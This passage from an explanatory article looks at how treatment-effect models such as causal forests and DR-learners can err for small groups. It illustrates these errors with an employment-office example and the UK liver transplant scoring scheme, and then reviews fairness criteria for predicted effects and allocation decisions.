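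An analyst who checks overlap for everyone at once can miss the gap. If the office trained 250 of the 500 people over 30 in group A and none of the 50 in group B, the propensity for people over 30 based on age alone is 250/550, or about 45%, which looks like adequate overlap.

Johansson and colleagues distinguish overlap from balance, the degree to which treated and untreated people have similar features. Overlap is enough with unlimited data, but when data is limited, poor balance means a model has to predict outcomes for many people unlike those it was trained on.

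Suppose that members of group B who take the course work four months a year, plus one month for each year of experience, up to a maximum of eight months. The ten people the office trained all have four years of experience or less. A model that fits a straight line to their results will predict all ten correctly. For someone with seven years of experience, it will predict 11 months of work instead of eight. If such people work six months without the course, the model will predict an effect of five months instead of two. Checking the model against the trained people would not reveal this error.

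### A limit on the error

Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, proved a bound that shows how these two problems, inaccurate outcome predictions and poor balance, contribute to errors in predicted effects:

$$E[\{\hat\tau(X) - \tau(X)\}^2] \;\le\; 2\,(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_0 + C \cdot D - 2\sigma^2)$$

The left side is the average squared error of the predicted effects. On the right, ε₁ is the average squared error when the model predicts the outcomes of treated people, and ε₀ is the same for untreated people. Both include random variation in the outcomes that no model could predict, so the bound subtracts 2σ² to account for it.

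D measures how much the features of treated and untreated people differ. To calculate it, one takes a family of functions of the features, compares each function's average among the treated with its average among the untreated, and keeps the largest gap. The constant C is larger if the model's errors can change sharply from one kind of person to another.

The model's predicted effects are accurate if it predicts recorded outcomes well and if treated and untreated people are similar. In a randomised trial, D is zero and only the prediction errors remain. In the straight-line example, ε₁ is as small as it can be, but D is large. Shalit and colleagues give the example of a drug that mostly rich patients receive, where a model may be unreliable at predicting how poor patients would fare on it.

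The bound assumes overlap and no hidden confounding. It is only an upper limit, so a large D doesn't prove that the errors are large. The left side is an average over the whole population, so errors can be large for a tenth of the population even when the bound is low. But the bound also applies to group B on its own, with its own ε₁, ε₀ and D. With only ten treated people, a model is unlikely to achieve a small ε₁, and if those ten are unusual members of the group, D is large as well.

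Shalit and colleagues used the bound to design neural networks that first transform people's features so that treated and untreated people look more alike, and then predict outcomes from the transformed features. The theorem requires the transformation to keep all the information in the features. Johansson (2018), in *Machine Learning Analysis of Heterogeneity in the Effect of Student Mindset Interventions*, tried this on the data about pupils that Athey and Wager also analysed. Treated and untreated pupils were already very similar, and the balancing step made almost no difference. The network estimated an average effect of 0.26 and predicted recorded outcomes equally well with or without it. The method can help more when treated and untreated people are less alike, but it can't supply the missing outcomes under treatment for kinds of people who were never treated.

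### Regularisation pulls a small group towards the majority

Regularisation is any technique that keeps a model simple so that it doesn't fit random noise. A common form penalises large differences between people. *Learning Overlapping Representations for the Estimation of Individualized Treatment Effects* (2020) argues that regularisation is especially important for effect models because half of the potential outcomes are always missing.

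The penalty has more influence where data are scarce. Suppose the office's model starts from group A's estimated effect and moves towards group B's own estimate only as far as the evidence justifies:

$$\text{prediction for B} = \hat\tau_A + w\,(\hat\tau_B - \hat\tau_A), \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + SE^2}$$

The analyst sets s based on how much they expect the groups' effects to differ, say 5 percentage points. With group B's standard error of 16.7 points, w is only 0.08. If the course adds 10 points in group A and 20 in group B, the model will on average predict 10.8 points for group B. If group B had as much data as group A, w would be 0.69 and the average prediction would be 16.9.

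Turning regularisation off wouldn't necessarily help. The office's own estimate for group B would be right on average but typically off by 17 points, while the regularised prediction is off by about 9. However, the regularised prediction understates the effect for group B nearly every time. If the course helped group B less than group A, the model would overstate the effect instead.

*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* gives the example of African Americans, who faced an above-average risk from Covid-19 but few of whom took part in vaccine trials. A model trained on such a trial would pull their estimated effect down towards the population average, and a health agency using the model might give them too little priority.

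Accuracy also depends on the type of model. Pryce and colleagues explain that when a T-learner uses regularised outcome models, their errors carry over directly into the predicted effects. In a causal forest, the rule for scoring splits acts like a penalty because it gives low scores to splits that separate a small group from a large one.

### A training objective that averages over everyone

Most models learn by minimising their average error over all the people in the data. If 90% of those people belong to group A and 10% to group B, a change that lowers group A's average error by 1 and raises group B's by 8 still lowers the overall average.

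In *CATE Estimation with Imbalanced Covariates*, an undergraduate honours thesis at Stanford, Zhao (2024) studied this problem in a simulated randomised trial. The trial had 4,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing. A tenth of all participants belonged to a minority group, and everyone had a 50% chance of treatment. Several features influenced the true treatment effect in the same way for both groups, but one further feature mattered only in the majority, where it increased the effect.

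Zhao first computed doubly robust pseudo-outcomes and then fitted a linear regression to them. The regression had a single coefficient for the additional feature, although the correct value was 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. With large samples, the coefficient approaches 0.9 because 90% of the people belong to the majority. The resulting squared error, which more data doesn't reduce, is 0.9² = 0.81 for the minority and 0.1² = 0.01 for the majority, a ratio of 81 to 1.

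An analyst can give each minority member more weight in the regression. Zhao's formulas yield these errors for three choices of weight, leaving out sampling error:

| Weight of each minority member | Coefficient | Error, minority | Error, majority | Average error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

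Giving each person in the minority a weight of 9 equalises the two groups' errors, but the majority's error grows 25-fold and the average error almost triples. A weight of 3 raises those two errors much less and still removes about a third of the minority's error. The analyst could also avoid this trade-off by giving the feature a separate coefficient for each group, but would then have only 400 people for estimating the minority's coefficient.

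A causal forest can make such distinctions by itself, and in Zhao's simulation reweighting harmed the majority much less with this method. As the minority's weight rose, its error fell substantially and the majority's rose only slightly. Beyond a weight of about 10, the minority's error stopped falling while the majority's kept rising. When the two groups' effects had nothing in common, every increase in the minority's weight raised the majority's error. When the effect was complicated and nonlinear, too much weight on the minority harmed both groups.

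Zhao also tried adding artificial minority members. One neural network is trained to generate records and another to tell them from real ones, until the two kinds are hard to distinguish. When the real and artificial minority members together numbered about 40% of the majority, the causal forest was equally accurate for both groups, and its errors had fallen for both. Adding many more made the predictions worse. In a harder version with only about 40 minority members, reweighting could not bring the minority's squared error below 1.5, but artificial data reduced it to about 0.4.

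This success may not carry over to real records. The generator was trained on the same 4,000 records as the forest, so it added no information about the minority, and the effects it generated were less accurate than the forest's own predictions. It probably helped by smoothing the data in a way that suited a simulation with simple, regular features.

Another option is to train a separate model for each group. In Zhao's simulation, when outcomes were easy to predict, separate forests were more accurate than a joint forest with any weighting. When random noise was five times as large as the predictable variation, a joint forest with the right weight predicted the minority's effects better and the majority's about equally well. With only 1,000 people in the training data, separate forests did clearly worse. Training on both groups together therefore helps a small group most when its own data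 are noisy, even though the joint model fits the majority better.

Zhao then applied both corrections to a real randomised trial of training under the US Job Training Partnership Act. After excluding incomplete records, the data covered 13,198 people, of whom 14.3% were at least 40 years old. The true effects were unknown, so Zhao measured whether the people the model ranked highest gained more in earnings than average. A score of zero means the ranking is no better than chance. For the over-40s, the uncorrected model scored well below zero. Reweighting brought the score to about zero, and artificial data made it positive.

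Reweighting also raised the score of the younger majority from about 100 to about 400, which Zhao calls unintuitive. The increase may be noise, since the effects in this trial were small and the measure relies on estimated pseudo-outcomes. The simulations are better evidence that the corrections can work. They also show that the right weight depends on how the groups' true effects differ, which an analyst doesn't know outside a simulation.

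### Equal numbers do not guarantee equal errors

Collecting the same number of records from each group may still leave one group with larger errors, as Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) show in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. They study a linear model used for two groups and analyze how much accuracy each group loses because the model learned from a limited sample. Their results concern predicting outcomes, not treatment effects.

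The model applies the same coefficients to both groups, but an error in a coefficient increases prediction error more in a group whose features vary more. Suppose the model overstates the value of a year's experience by 0.1 months of work. In a group where experience typically differs from the average by two years, this adds (0.1 × 2)² = 0.04 to the squared error. Where it typically differs by five years, it adds 0.25. If the features vary equally in both groups, the expected loss of accuracy is the same, even if one group supplied far more of the data.

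Simulations confirmed the pattern. When each group had 30 people but one group's features varied 2.5 times as much, that group lost more accuracy. When one group had 50 people and the other had 30 but their features varied equally, both lost roughly the same amount of accuracy.

Fallah and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of records between the groups to minimise the combined error. If the analyst already knows how the features vary, more records should come from the group with more variable features or noisier outcomes, or from the group whose errors the analyst considers more important. If the analyst has to learn how the features vary from the same data, and the features predict outcomes very differently in the two groups, a more even division is better. Neither rule guarantees equal errors. In any one sample, chance can make the model more accurate for one group than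 the ideal compromise would be, while the other group loses more accuracy than the first gains, so a small loss in overall accuracy can hide a larger shift between groups.

The final step of a DR-learner also fits one regression to all groups, so a similar imbalance probably arises in predicted effects. The number of treated people in each group would matter too, because it determines how noisy the group's pseudo-outcomes are.

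### How inaccurate the models are for everyone

Treatment effect predictions often have large errors for everybody, and the errors are even larger for small groups. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, tested 16 CATE models on data from 12 large randomised trials. From each trial, they drew samples in which treated and untreated people differed, to imitate observational data. They trained the models on these samples and evaluated them on other participants in the same trial, whose treatment was still random. They used 36 versions of the sampling procedure and repeated each 100 times per trial, which produced 43,200 datasets.

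They could not calculate the models' errors directly, but the average squared error has three parts:

$$E[\{\hat\tau(X) - \tau(X)\}^2] = E[\tau(X)^2] + E[\hat\tau(X)^2] - 2E[\tau(X)\,\hat\tau(X)]$$

The first part is the same for every model. Yu and Sun estimated the sum of the other two parts from the trial data, using the known probability of treatment. If that sum is above zero, the model is less accurate than one that predicts no effect for anyone.

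Of the trained models, 62% were worse than predicting no effect. In datasets where it was useful to predict the same effect for everyone, only 20% of the models did better than that constant prediction. Causal forests were worse than predicting no effect 76% of the time, and the two versions of the DR-learner 59% and 71% of the time. The most reliable model, an S-learner built from boosted decision trees, was worse in only 6% of datasets. One possible reason is that S-learners tend to make little use of the treatment, so their predicted effects stay small. This can hide a real difference in a small group, but it also makes the model less likely to predict differences that don't exist.

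The 43,200 datasets come from only 12 trials, and in some of these the true effects may have varied so little that it was hard to improve on predicting the same effect for everyone. Yu and Sun also suggest that careful tuning for each problem could improve the models. They did not report errors by social group, but their results still matter for comparisons between groups because a model can be equally accurate for two groups without being useful for either.

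### When the population differs from the training data

A model may also be used on people who differ from those in its training data. Yu and Sun prove that analysts can use data from one population to compare models' errors in another, by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are more common in the second. This requires that people with the same features have the same average treatment effect in both populations, and that every kind of person in the second population appears in the first.

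Even when both conditions hold, reweighting can make estimates much less precise. Suppose that older members of group B make up 1% of the training data but 20% of the people whom the office will now serve. A training set of 1,000 records then includes ten of them, and each has to count 20 times. An average over the reweighted records is about as precise as one based on 215 people drawn from the new population. Reweighting cannot help if the training data contain no one from the group, as is the case for patients aged 80 or over in the diabetes model.

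More data from the same source often has the same gaps and imbalances. If the office keeps training only young members of group B, a million new records won't show how the course affects older ones. If it keeps training a random tenth of the group, the standard error shrinks only slowly. To estimate group B's average effect as precisely as it now estimates group A's, the office would need 2,500 records from group B, or 25,000 in total, because only one applicant in ten belongs to that group. By then group A's standard error would have fallen to 0.7 points, still a fifth of group B's. If the office trained half of group B instead, 900 records from that group would be enough.

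## How does an error in a predicted effect become a disadvantage for a group?

An error in a predicted effect harms people only when someone acts on the prediction. The harm depends on both the error and the rule used to turn predictions into treatment decisions. For example, decision-makers might treat everyone whose predicted gain reaches a threshold, or rank people by predicted gain and treat those at the top until the places run out.

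### Where the threshold lies

Suppose a training course would raise the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points for 30% of applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and do nothing for the rest. The average effect in each group is then 6 points. The office trains everyone with a predicted gain of at least 10 points.

For group A, the model predicts each person's effect exactly, as either 20 or 0 points. Group B is small, so regularisation pulls its predictions towards the average of 6, leaving each one only a quarter as far from 6 as the person's true effect. The model predicts 6 + 14/4 = 9.5 points for those who would gain 20 and 6 − 6/4 = 4.5 points for those who would gain nothing, so nobody in group B reaches the threshold.

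| Threshold | Trained in A | Trained in B | Result per 1,000 applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30% | nobody | 300 people who would gain miss the course |
| 7 points | 30% | 30% | the right 300 people take the course |
| 4 points | 30% | everyone | 700 people take the course for nothing |

With a threshold of 10, the error means group B gets 60 fewer jobs per 1,000 applicants. With a threshold of 4, it makes 700 people spend weeks on a useless course, and if the treatment were a drug, they would risk its side effects. With a threshold of 7, the error does no harm.

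An auditor could easily miss the problem because the average prediction for group B is correct, at 6 points, and the model ranks the group's members in the right order. The only error is that the predictions are too close together, which matters when the threshold falls outside their narrow range.

### Ranking for a fixed number of places

Errors in group A's predictions affect group B when places are limited and the office ranks everyone together, but not when the office applies a threshold and has enough places. Suppose the course would raise the chance of getting a job by 8 percentage points for everyone in group A and 9 for everyone in group B. The model predicts 9 for group B but 10 for group A, an overestimate of 25% like the one in the simulation by Brooks and colleagues. If each group has 1,000 applicants and the office has 1,000 places, group A gets all of them. The course then leads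 to 80 extra jobs instead of 90, and none go to group B, even though the model's predictions for group B were correct.

A ranking can also shut out a group without reducing the total benefit. In the earlier example with shrunken predictions, suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the office for a total of 300 places. The 300 people in group A with predictions of 20 get all the places, and 60 of them find work because of the course. No other choice of 300 people would have led to more jobs, so the rule would get a perfect score in an evaluation that counted only jobs. But 300 people in group B who would have gained just as much had no chance of a place.

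Since 2018, the United Kingdom has ranked patients by predicted benefit when offering many of its donated livers. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and the centres chose patients by estimated need. The new system uses one model to predict a patient's survival on the waiting list and another to predict survival after a transplant. The difference between the two predictions is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, so the method resembles a T-learner.

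In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace a disadvantage for younger patients to the decision to count only the first five years of survival in the matching score. This limit was apparently chosen because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Suppose a young patient would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, while an older patient would live one year without and 12 with. The transplant would add 37 years for the young patient and 11 for the older one. Counting only five years reduces the gains to two years for the young patient and four for the older one, so the older patient ranks first. A patient group warned of this effect in 2015, three years before the system started.

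The severity of the disadvantage is disputed. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The health service replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that young patients could get a liver through the score, but not whether they got one as often as equally ill older patients.

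The waiting-list model wrongly predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients who did not have cancer. This made their predicted benefit from a transplant too small, so for the first three years they rarely received a liver through the score. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the error arose because the predictions for the two groups came from separate models trained on different patient populations.

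The health service revised the calculation in 2022, partly to correct this problem, but kept the five-year limit. In the *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), published by the charity PSC Support, patient groups asked for a review of how the score weighs age. Manas (2025) reports in *Medical Director Bulletin* that a committee has since finished reviewing the scheme and that its work is moving into implementation.

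### Accurate predictions from less informative records

A group can be at a disadvantage even if the model estimates every CATE exactly. Suppose again that 30% of each group, the people whose skills are out of date, would gain 20 points from the course. Group A's files contain detailed work histories, so the model can identify these people. Many members of group B have worked informally, and their files contain nothing that separates those who would gain from those who wouldn't. The correct CATE for everyone in group B is then 6 points.

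In group B, the office again trains nobody with a threshold of 10 and everybody with a threshold of 4. These are the same decisions as with the shrunken predictions. Shrunken predictions still rank people correctly, so a lower threshold for group B could select the right 300 out of 1,000, but here no threshold can. If the office drew 300 names from group B by lottery, about 90 of those people would gain from the course, and it would lead to 18 extra jobs instead of 60. More records of the same kind would not help, because the office needs new information about its applicants, such as when they last used their skills.

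### Benefit and need

So far the harm has come from failing to treat people who would gain. Some people object to choosing whom to treat by how much they would gain, because this can pass over those who are worst off. Of the four applicants in the first example, Carla would work three months a year with or without the course. A ranking by effect puts her last, even though only Ana would work less than Carla without the course.

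In *The High-benefit Approach*, Inoue (2025) argues for choosing patients for treatment by their expected benefit. Doctors usually give priority to patients at high risk, but these patients don't always respond to treatment and may suffer side effects without benefiting. Inoue and colleagues used a causal forest to re-analyse a large randomised trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. They estimated that treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by an average of 1.65 percentage points, while treating those with a predicted benefit above zero lowered it by 9.36 points. These are averages per treated patient, so the total number of cases each rule would prevent also depends on how many patients it selects.

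Choosing patients by benefit can favour people the health system has neglected. In a randomised study in Oregon, public health insurance had no clear average effect on blood pressure, but Inoue and colleagues found a subgroup whose blood pressure did improve. These people had previously spent little or nothing on health care. A system that ranked patients by expected costs, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues examined, would probably have put them near the bottom.

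For patients at high risk who would gain little, Inoue recommends looking for other treatments that might work better. This answers the objection only if such a treatment exists and someone pays for it. Rehill and Biddle worry that officials will instead treat a low predicted effect as a sign that a person doesn't deserve help. They point out that deprivation can itself make a programme less effective. In Niger, very poor households benefited more from cash payments when the money came by mobile phone. If the government extended these payments to remote areas with poor mobile coverage, people there would probably gain less because they already lacked a service that others had.

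A low predicted effect may also reflect differences in the treatment people received. Rehill and Biddle cite a training programme in which men more often learned trades and women more often trained for lower-paid service jobs. A model that treats both as "training" will predict a smaller effect for women. The same prediction could lead an office to offer women different courses or to admit fewer women.

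*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there can be strong moral reasons to allocate treatment by need, and that effects are much harder to estimate than risks. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used data from five randomised trials to compare treating the people with the worst predicted outcomes against treating those with the largest predicted effects. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery.

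People at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but the estimates were very uncertain, and in the job-training trial risk and benefit were almost unrelated. Choosing whom to treat by predicted effect clearly worked better than choosing by risk only in the trial of small classes. In the trials of grants and the sore-throat treatment, choosing by risk did at least as well, even for a policymaker who cared only about the total benefit. The trials apparently had too little data for the models to learn who would benefit most.

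Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by ranking people on their own pseudo-outcomes, which include each person's actual result. Choosing by effect did better in all five trials. To imitate biased observational data, they removed up to 40% of the treated people who had gained most and of the untreated people with the smallest estimated effects. Choosing by effect still usually did better. In most comparisons, choosing by risk did better only if the policymaker valued a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain for someone at the 25th.

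These results show what much better predictions could achieve, since no real office knows a person's result in advance. The simulated bias also followed the same rule for everyone, which may leave the ranking largely intact, whereas hidden confounding in only one group can move that whole group down the list. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison assumes the aim is to improve people's outcomes. It doesn't settle the matter for someone who thinks those in greatest need have a claim to help regardless of how much they would gain.

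### Equal treatment rates and equal outcomes

A policymaker might try to combine these aims by maximising the total benefit while limiting inequality. He, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, studied two such limits. The first caps the difference between groups in the share of people treated, among people the model considers alike. The second caps the difference between the groups' average outcomes after treatment. They used causal trees to estimate effects and then calculated the best policy within the limits.

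The first test used 6,000 simulated people in two groups of about equal size. Without treatment, everyone had an outcome of zero. With treatment, a person's outcome was x in one group and 1.4x in the protected group, where x was a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If similar people in both groups must have the same chance of treatment, a policy that raises the first group's average outcome by g raises the protected group's by 1.4g. The average improvement across the two groups is 1.2g and the gap between them is 0.4g, so the improvement is three times the gap. Halving the permitted gap therefore halves the improvement, and allowing no gap means treating nobody.

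Letting the treatment rates differ makes the conflict much less severe. If at most 80% of people can be treated, the best policy with equal rates improves the average outcome by about 0.58 and creates a gap of 0.19. If the rates for similar people may differ by 25 percentage points, an improvement of about 0.44 is possible with no gap, according to the formula. He, Guo and colleagues describe such policies as affirmative action for the protected group, but in this simulation closing the gap means treating more of the other group, because the protected group gains more from treatment.

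The second test used data on about 2,000 American counties. The treatment was above-median school funding, and the outcome was the average test score. The study compared counties with above-median and below-median shares of Black households. Scores already differed between these two groups, so when few counties could receive more funding and both groups had to receive it at the same rate, no policy could meet a strict limit on the score gap. Allowing different rates made stricter limits achievable and raised the predicted average score.

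In one version, at most 40% of counties could receive the extra funding and the gap could not exceed a quarter of a standard deviation. With equal rates, the money went largely to counties in California, Texas and Georgia, where the model predicted large effects. When the rates could differ, many counties in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas also had a high chance of receiving it. These improvements are predictions, and because nobody assigned school funding at random, a hidden confounder could distort both the estimated effects and the policies based on them.

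### When a person makes the final decision

Rehill and Biddle argue that fairness rules of this kind suit few effect models, because most inform an official who then decides, which they call indirect power. The official can weigh need, rights and other evidence, so the main danger is that the model's predictions mislead the official. Forcing predictions to be equal across groups could increase that danger. If a language minority gains less from a programme because nobody offers it in their language, the official needs to see the difference to fix it. If the model's predictions determined eligibility, the same difference would exclude the minority, and Rehill and Biddle agree that fairness rules could then be useful.

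Rehill and Biddle identify several ways in which a model could mislead. People tend to defer to tools they don't understand (automation bias). Causal forests also understate uncertainty, because their error estimates leave out errors in the first-stage models of outcomes and propensities. Officials who have a list of individual effects may also be tempted to restrict a programme they would otherwise have offered to everyone. Rehill and Biddle mention studies that used causal forests to decide which households should not receive prompts to save energy, even though the prompts might have had a small positive effect on those households. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of harm from effect models and are partly speculating.

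Rehill and Biddle wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, no government had yet given a causal model direct power over decisions. The Swiss employment pilot fits that description, since caseworkers kept full discretion, but the liver scheme doesn't. By 2023, a British public body had been using the scheme to rank patients by predicted benefit for five years, although with conventional survival models and not machine learning. Doctors can decline a liver on a patient's behalf, but Narayanan and colleagues report that doctors cannot override the score and patients cannot appeal.

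Even there, the score controls only part of the system. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 35% of the 28,659 offers between March 2018 and September 2025 were to named patients. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, for example, still went to transplant centres rather than named patients.

Human involvement is also little safeguard if people don't know what to look for. The young patient at the centre of the *Financial Times* investigation found that her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of the score. In the employment office, a caseworker who sees a prediction of 9.5 for one applicant and 20 for another has no reason to suspect that both would gain equally. To correct the error, they would have to know that the model compresses predictions for group B.

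### Decisions shape the next model's data

When a group is denied treatment, the next model's data will include fewer treated cases from that group. In the earlier example, group B had ten trained and 90 untrained people, the standard error was 16.7 points, and the group's own results had a weight of only 0.08. Suppose another 1,000 members of group B apply during the next year.

| Decision about the 1,000 new applicants | Standard error afterwards | Weight of group B's own results |
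|---|---|---|
| The office trains none of them | 15.9 points | 0.09 |
| The office trains 100, chosen by lottery | 5.0 points | 0.50 |

If the model wrongly predicts a small effect for group B and the office therefore trains none of its members, the new records do almost nothing to correct the mistake. If the office then discards its old files and retrains the model on recent ones, the data contain no trained members of group B, so overlap fails. Training everyone in group B also causes overlap to fail, because the office then has no recent untrained members for comparison.

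The liver scheme updated its survival estimates in October 2022. Any estimate based on records from after 2018 depends partly on which patients were selected using the score. If a group's scores keep its members from being selected, fewer transplants will be recorded for that group, unless its members receive livers another way. The employment office could provide another way into its own programme by filling some places by lottery, though some of those places would go to people who will gain nothing.

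## Which fairness criteria apply to predicted effects and to the decisions based on them?

In the earlier examples, group B ended up with less accurate predictions, fewer places on the course or fewer jobs. Fixing one of these problems doesn't always fix the others. Researchers have therefore defined many fairness criteria, which are conditions that a set of predictions or decisions meets or fails. In the formulas below, G is a person's group, and D is 1 if the treatment rule selects the person for treatment and 0 otherwise.

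Several of these criteria have "counterfactual" in their name, and the word has two meanings. It can refer to what would happen to a person under a different treatment, such as how long Ana would have worked without the course. It can also refer to what a model would predict for a person who had belonged to a different group, such as its prediction for Ana if she had been a man. A model can be fair in one sense and unfair in the other. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses this distinction to divide the causal criteria into two categories.

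### If the person had belonged to another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Applied to a predicted effect, the condition is:

$$P(\hat\tau_{G \leftarrow g} = t \mid X = x, G = g) = P(\hat\tau_{G \leftarrow g'} = t \mid X = x, G = g)$$

This must hold for every value t and every other group g′. The left side describes the prediction for a person with features x in their actual group g. The right side describes the prediction for the same person if they had belonged to g′, including any changes that belonging to g′ would have made to their features.

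To calculate the right side, the analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each feature arises from group membership, other features and unrecorded background factors. The calculation then has three steps.

1. Infer the person's likely background factors from their record.
2. Replace their group with g′.
3. Recalculate their features from the equations and run the prediction model on the result.

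Removing a protected attribute can make prices less fair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge members of this group. If group membership adds a fixed amount to a person's liking for red, an insurer that also knows the driver's group can subtract that amount. The remainder reflects the driver's aggressiveness, which would be the same if the driver belonged to another group.

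Counterfactual fairness can also give people credit for overcoming obstacles. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses two law-school applicants with the same score, one of whom has a disability that limits study time. Suppose both scored 60, but the disabled applicant would have scored 80 without the disability and the other applicant would have scored 40 with it. A prediction based on the average of each applicant's actual and hypothetical scores would use 70 for the disabled applicant and 50 for the other. Each applicant's prediction would be the same with or without the disability, and the prediction favours the applicant who earned the same score in harder circumstances.

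Critics object that the causal model depends on assumptions nobody can test. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments. For example, a model might score each applicant by rank within their own group, so the scores have the same distribution among women and men. The scores are counterfactually fair if a woman at the 80th percentile would also have been at the 80th percentile as a man, but no data can show whether she would have been.

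In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness requires little more than the same distribution of predictions in every group. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replies that the two criteria coincide only under strong assumptions about how the same person would have fared in each group. He gives an example of scores that have the same distribution in both groups but can still be counterfactually unfair.

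Some statisticians also doubt that it makes sense to speak of changing a person's race or sex, since no intervention could do so. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by studying perceived race, for example by changing the name on a job application. Silva thinks the general objection wrongly rules out race as a cause of anything. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that users of the criterion must still choose which alternative worlds to consider and how closely those worlds should resemble ours. For example, Ana as a man might have had the same schooling and work history, or quite different ones.

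Decisions about treatment raise a more practical difficulty. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, describe a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. She might not have needed a tutor if she had been a boy, so a rule based on that alternative world might not give her one, even though she needs one in the actual world to make up for the discrimination.

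Predicted effects raise the same problem. Suppose a course would add two months of work for a mother without child care, but would have added eight if she had been a man. Predicting five months regardless of her sex would be wrong in either case. An employment office needs to know that she would gain two months, and that providing child care might increase her gain.

Silva similarly concedes that a business owner who faces local prejudice may not benefit from a loan if that prejudice makes the business likely to fail. He suggests that society should share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds, so that lenders have less reason to turn these owners away.

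Counterfactual fairness can also require a decision-maker to give everyone the same chance. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that knows only each applicant's race and test score. Under the criterion, the highest chance of admission given to any applicant must equal the average chance at the scores that applicant could have had in the other group. If the applicant could have had any score, everyone in that group must have the same high chance, because a single lower one would reduce the average. The same reasoning applies in reverse, so the college must admit everyone with the same probability. If belonging to the other group would instead shift every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could set a separate cutoff for each group, that many points apart.

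A looser version, path-specific fairness, permits group membership to influence decisions by some routes but not others. The college might accept an influence through academic preparation but not one through access to test coaching. This criterion still requires the causal model, along with a judgment about which routes are legitimate.

### Criteria for predictions

The remaining criteria compare groups as they are. Equal error requires the model to be equally accurate for each group:

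$$E[\{\hat\tau(X) - \tau(X)\}^2 \mid G = a] = E[\{\hat\tau(X) - \tau(X)\}^2 \mid G = b]$$

Requiring equal squared error across groups is meant to let members of every group rely on the predictions to the same degree. However, an analyst can also meet this criterion by making predictions worse for the group with the more accurate ones. Squaring the errors also hides their direction. If a model overestimates every effect by five points in group A and underestimates every effect by five points in group B, the squared errors are equal, but ranking people by predicted effect gives group A a ten-point advantage over group B.

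Another useful criterion is that the average prediction in each group should equal the group average treatment effect (GATE). *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* defines group bias as the gap between the two, with the GATE measured in a randomised experiment. This gap can exist even when predictions are right on average for the whole population. For example, if one group has 150 people and the other has 100, overestimating the effect by two points in the first group cancels out underestimating it by three points in the second.

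Calibration within groups is stricter. Among group members who receive the same predicted effect, the true average effect must equal the prediction:

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid \hat\tau(X) = t, G = g] = t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and } g$$

A prediction of ten points then means the same thing for everyone, and a caseworker doesn't have to adjust it for the applicant's group. The shrunken predictions in the earlier example fail this test because people with a prediction of 9.5 points would have gained 20.

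Calibrated predictions can still be of little use to one group. In the earlier example, group B's files lacked detailed work histories. Exact CATEs for both groups would satisfy calibration and equal error, but the office couldn't tell from them who in group B would gain.

A third possibility is to require that predicted effects be independent of group, so that they have the same distribution everywhere:

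$$P(\hat\tau(X) \le t \mid G = a) = P(\hat\tau(X) \le t \mid G = b) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Requiring equal predictions across groups makes sense if one believes that the differences between groups come from distorted records. In the hidden confounding example, equal predictions would at least not have shown a false loss for group B alone. But if the groups do benefit differently, the criterion hides the difference from officials who could act on it.

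Requiring predicted effects to have the same distribution in every group also conflicts with calibration. Calibrated predictions for a group average out to its group average treatment effect (GATE). If two groups have different GATEs, their calibrated predictions cannot have the same distribution, so an analyst has to give up one of the two criteria.

### Equal treatment rates

For decisions, the simplest criterion is that the rule treats the same share of each group:

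$$P(D = 1 \mid G = a) = P(D = 1 \mid G = b)$$

*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) calls this action fairness and connects it with laws against discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't involve outcomes, so distorted outcome records can't make an unequal rule look equal, and a group keeps its share of places even if the model underestimates how much its members would gain.

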